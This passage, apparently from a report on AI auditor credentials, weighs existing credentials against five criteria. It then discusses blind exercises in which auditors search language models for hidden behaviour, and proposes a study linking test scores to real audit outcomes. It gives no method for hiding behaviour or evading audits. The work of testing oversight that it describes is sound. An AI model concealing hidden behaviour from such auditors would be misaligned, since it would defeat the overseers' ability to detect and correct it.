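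| Designation under California's SB 813 | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | None yet | Undecided |

No credential in the table meets all five criteria, and none already in use both covers the right field and includes a practical test. The EU's conditions are the closest to the right field, but a company can satisfy them with an evaluator's CV. ABB's course comes closest to a good test, but it is for another industry.

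The blind exercises are not credentials, but they test competence better than most entries in the table because they involve practical work on real language models, with known answers. However, they cover only the search for hidden behaviour, so even a perfect score would not show whether an auditor understands biology or can judge a safety case.

Evidence that test scores predict performance in real audits will take the longest to obtain. Researchers could give a group of auditors 18 models each in a blind test, follow their real audits for two years, and check whether high scorers missed fewer of the problems that users and later auditors discovered. Developers would have to give the researchers access to confidential reports, and auditors would have to agree to have their performance tracked. The study would also need far more auditors than the five teams and one researcher who took part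 in the blind exercises, and its results would describe how well they had audited the models of two years earlier.
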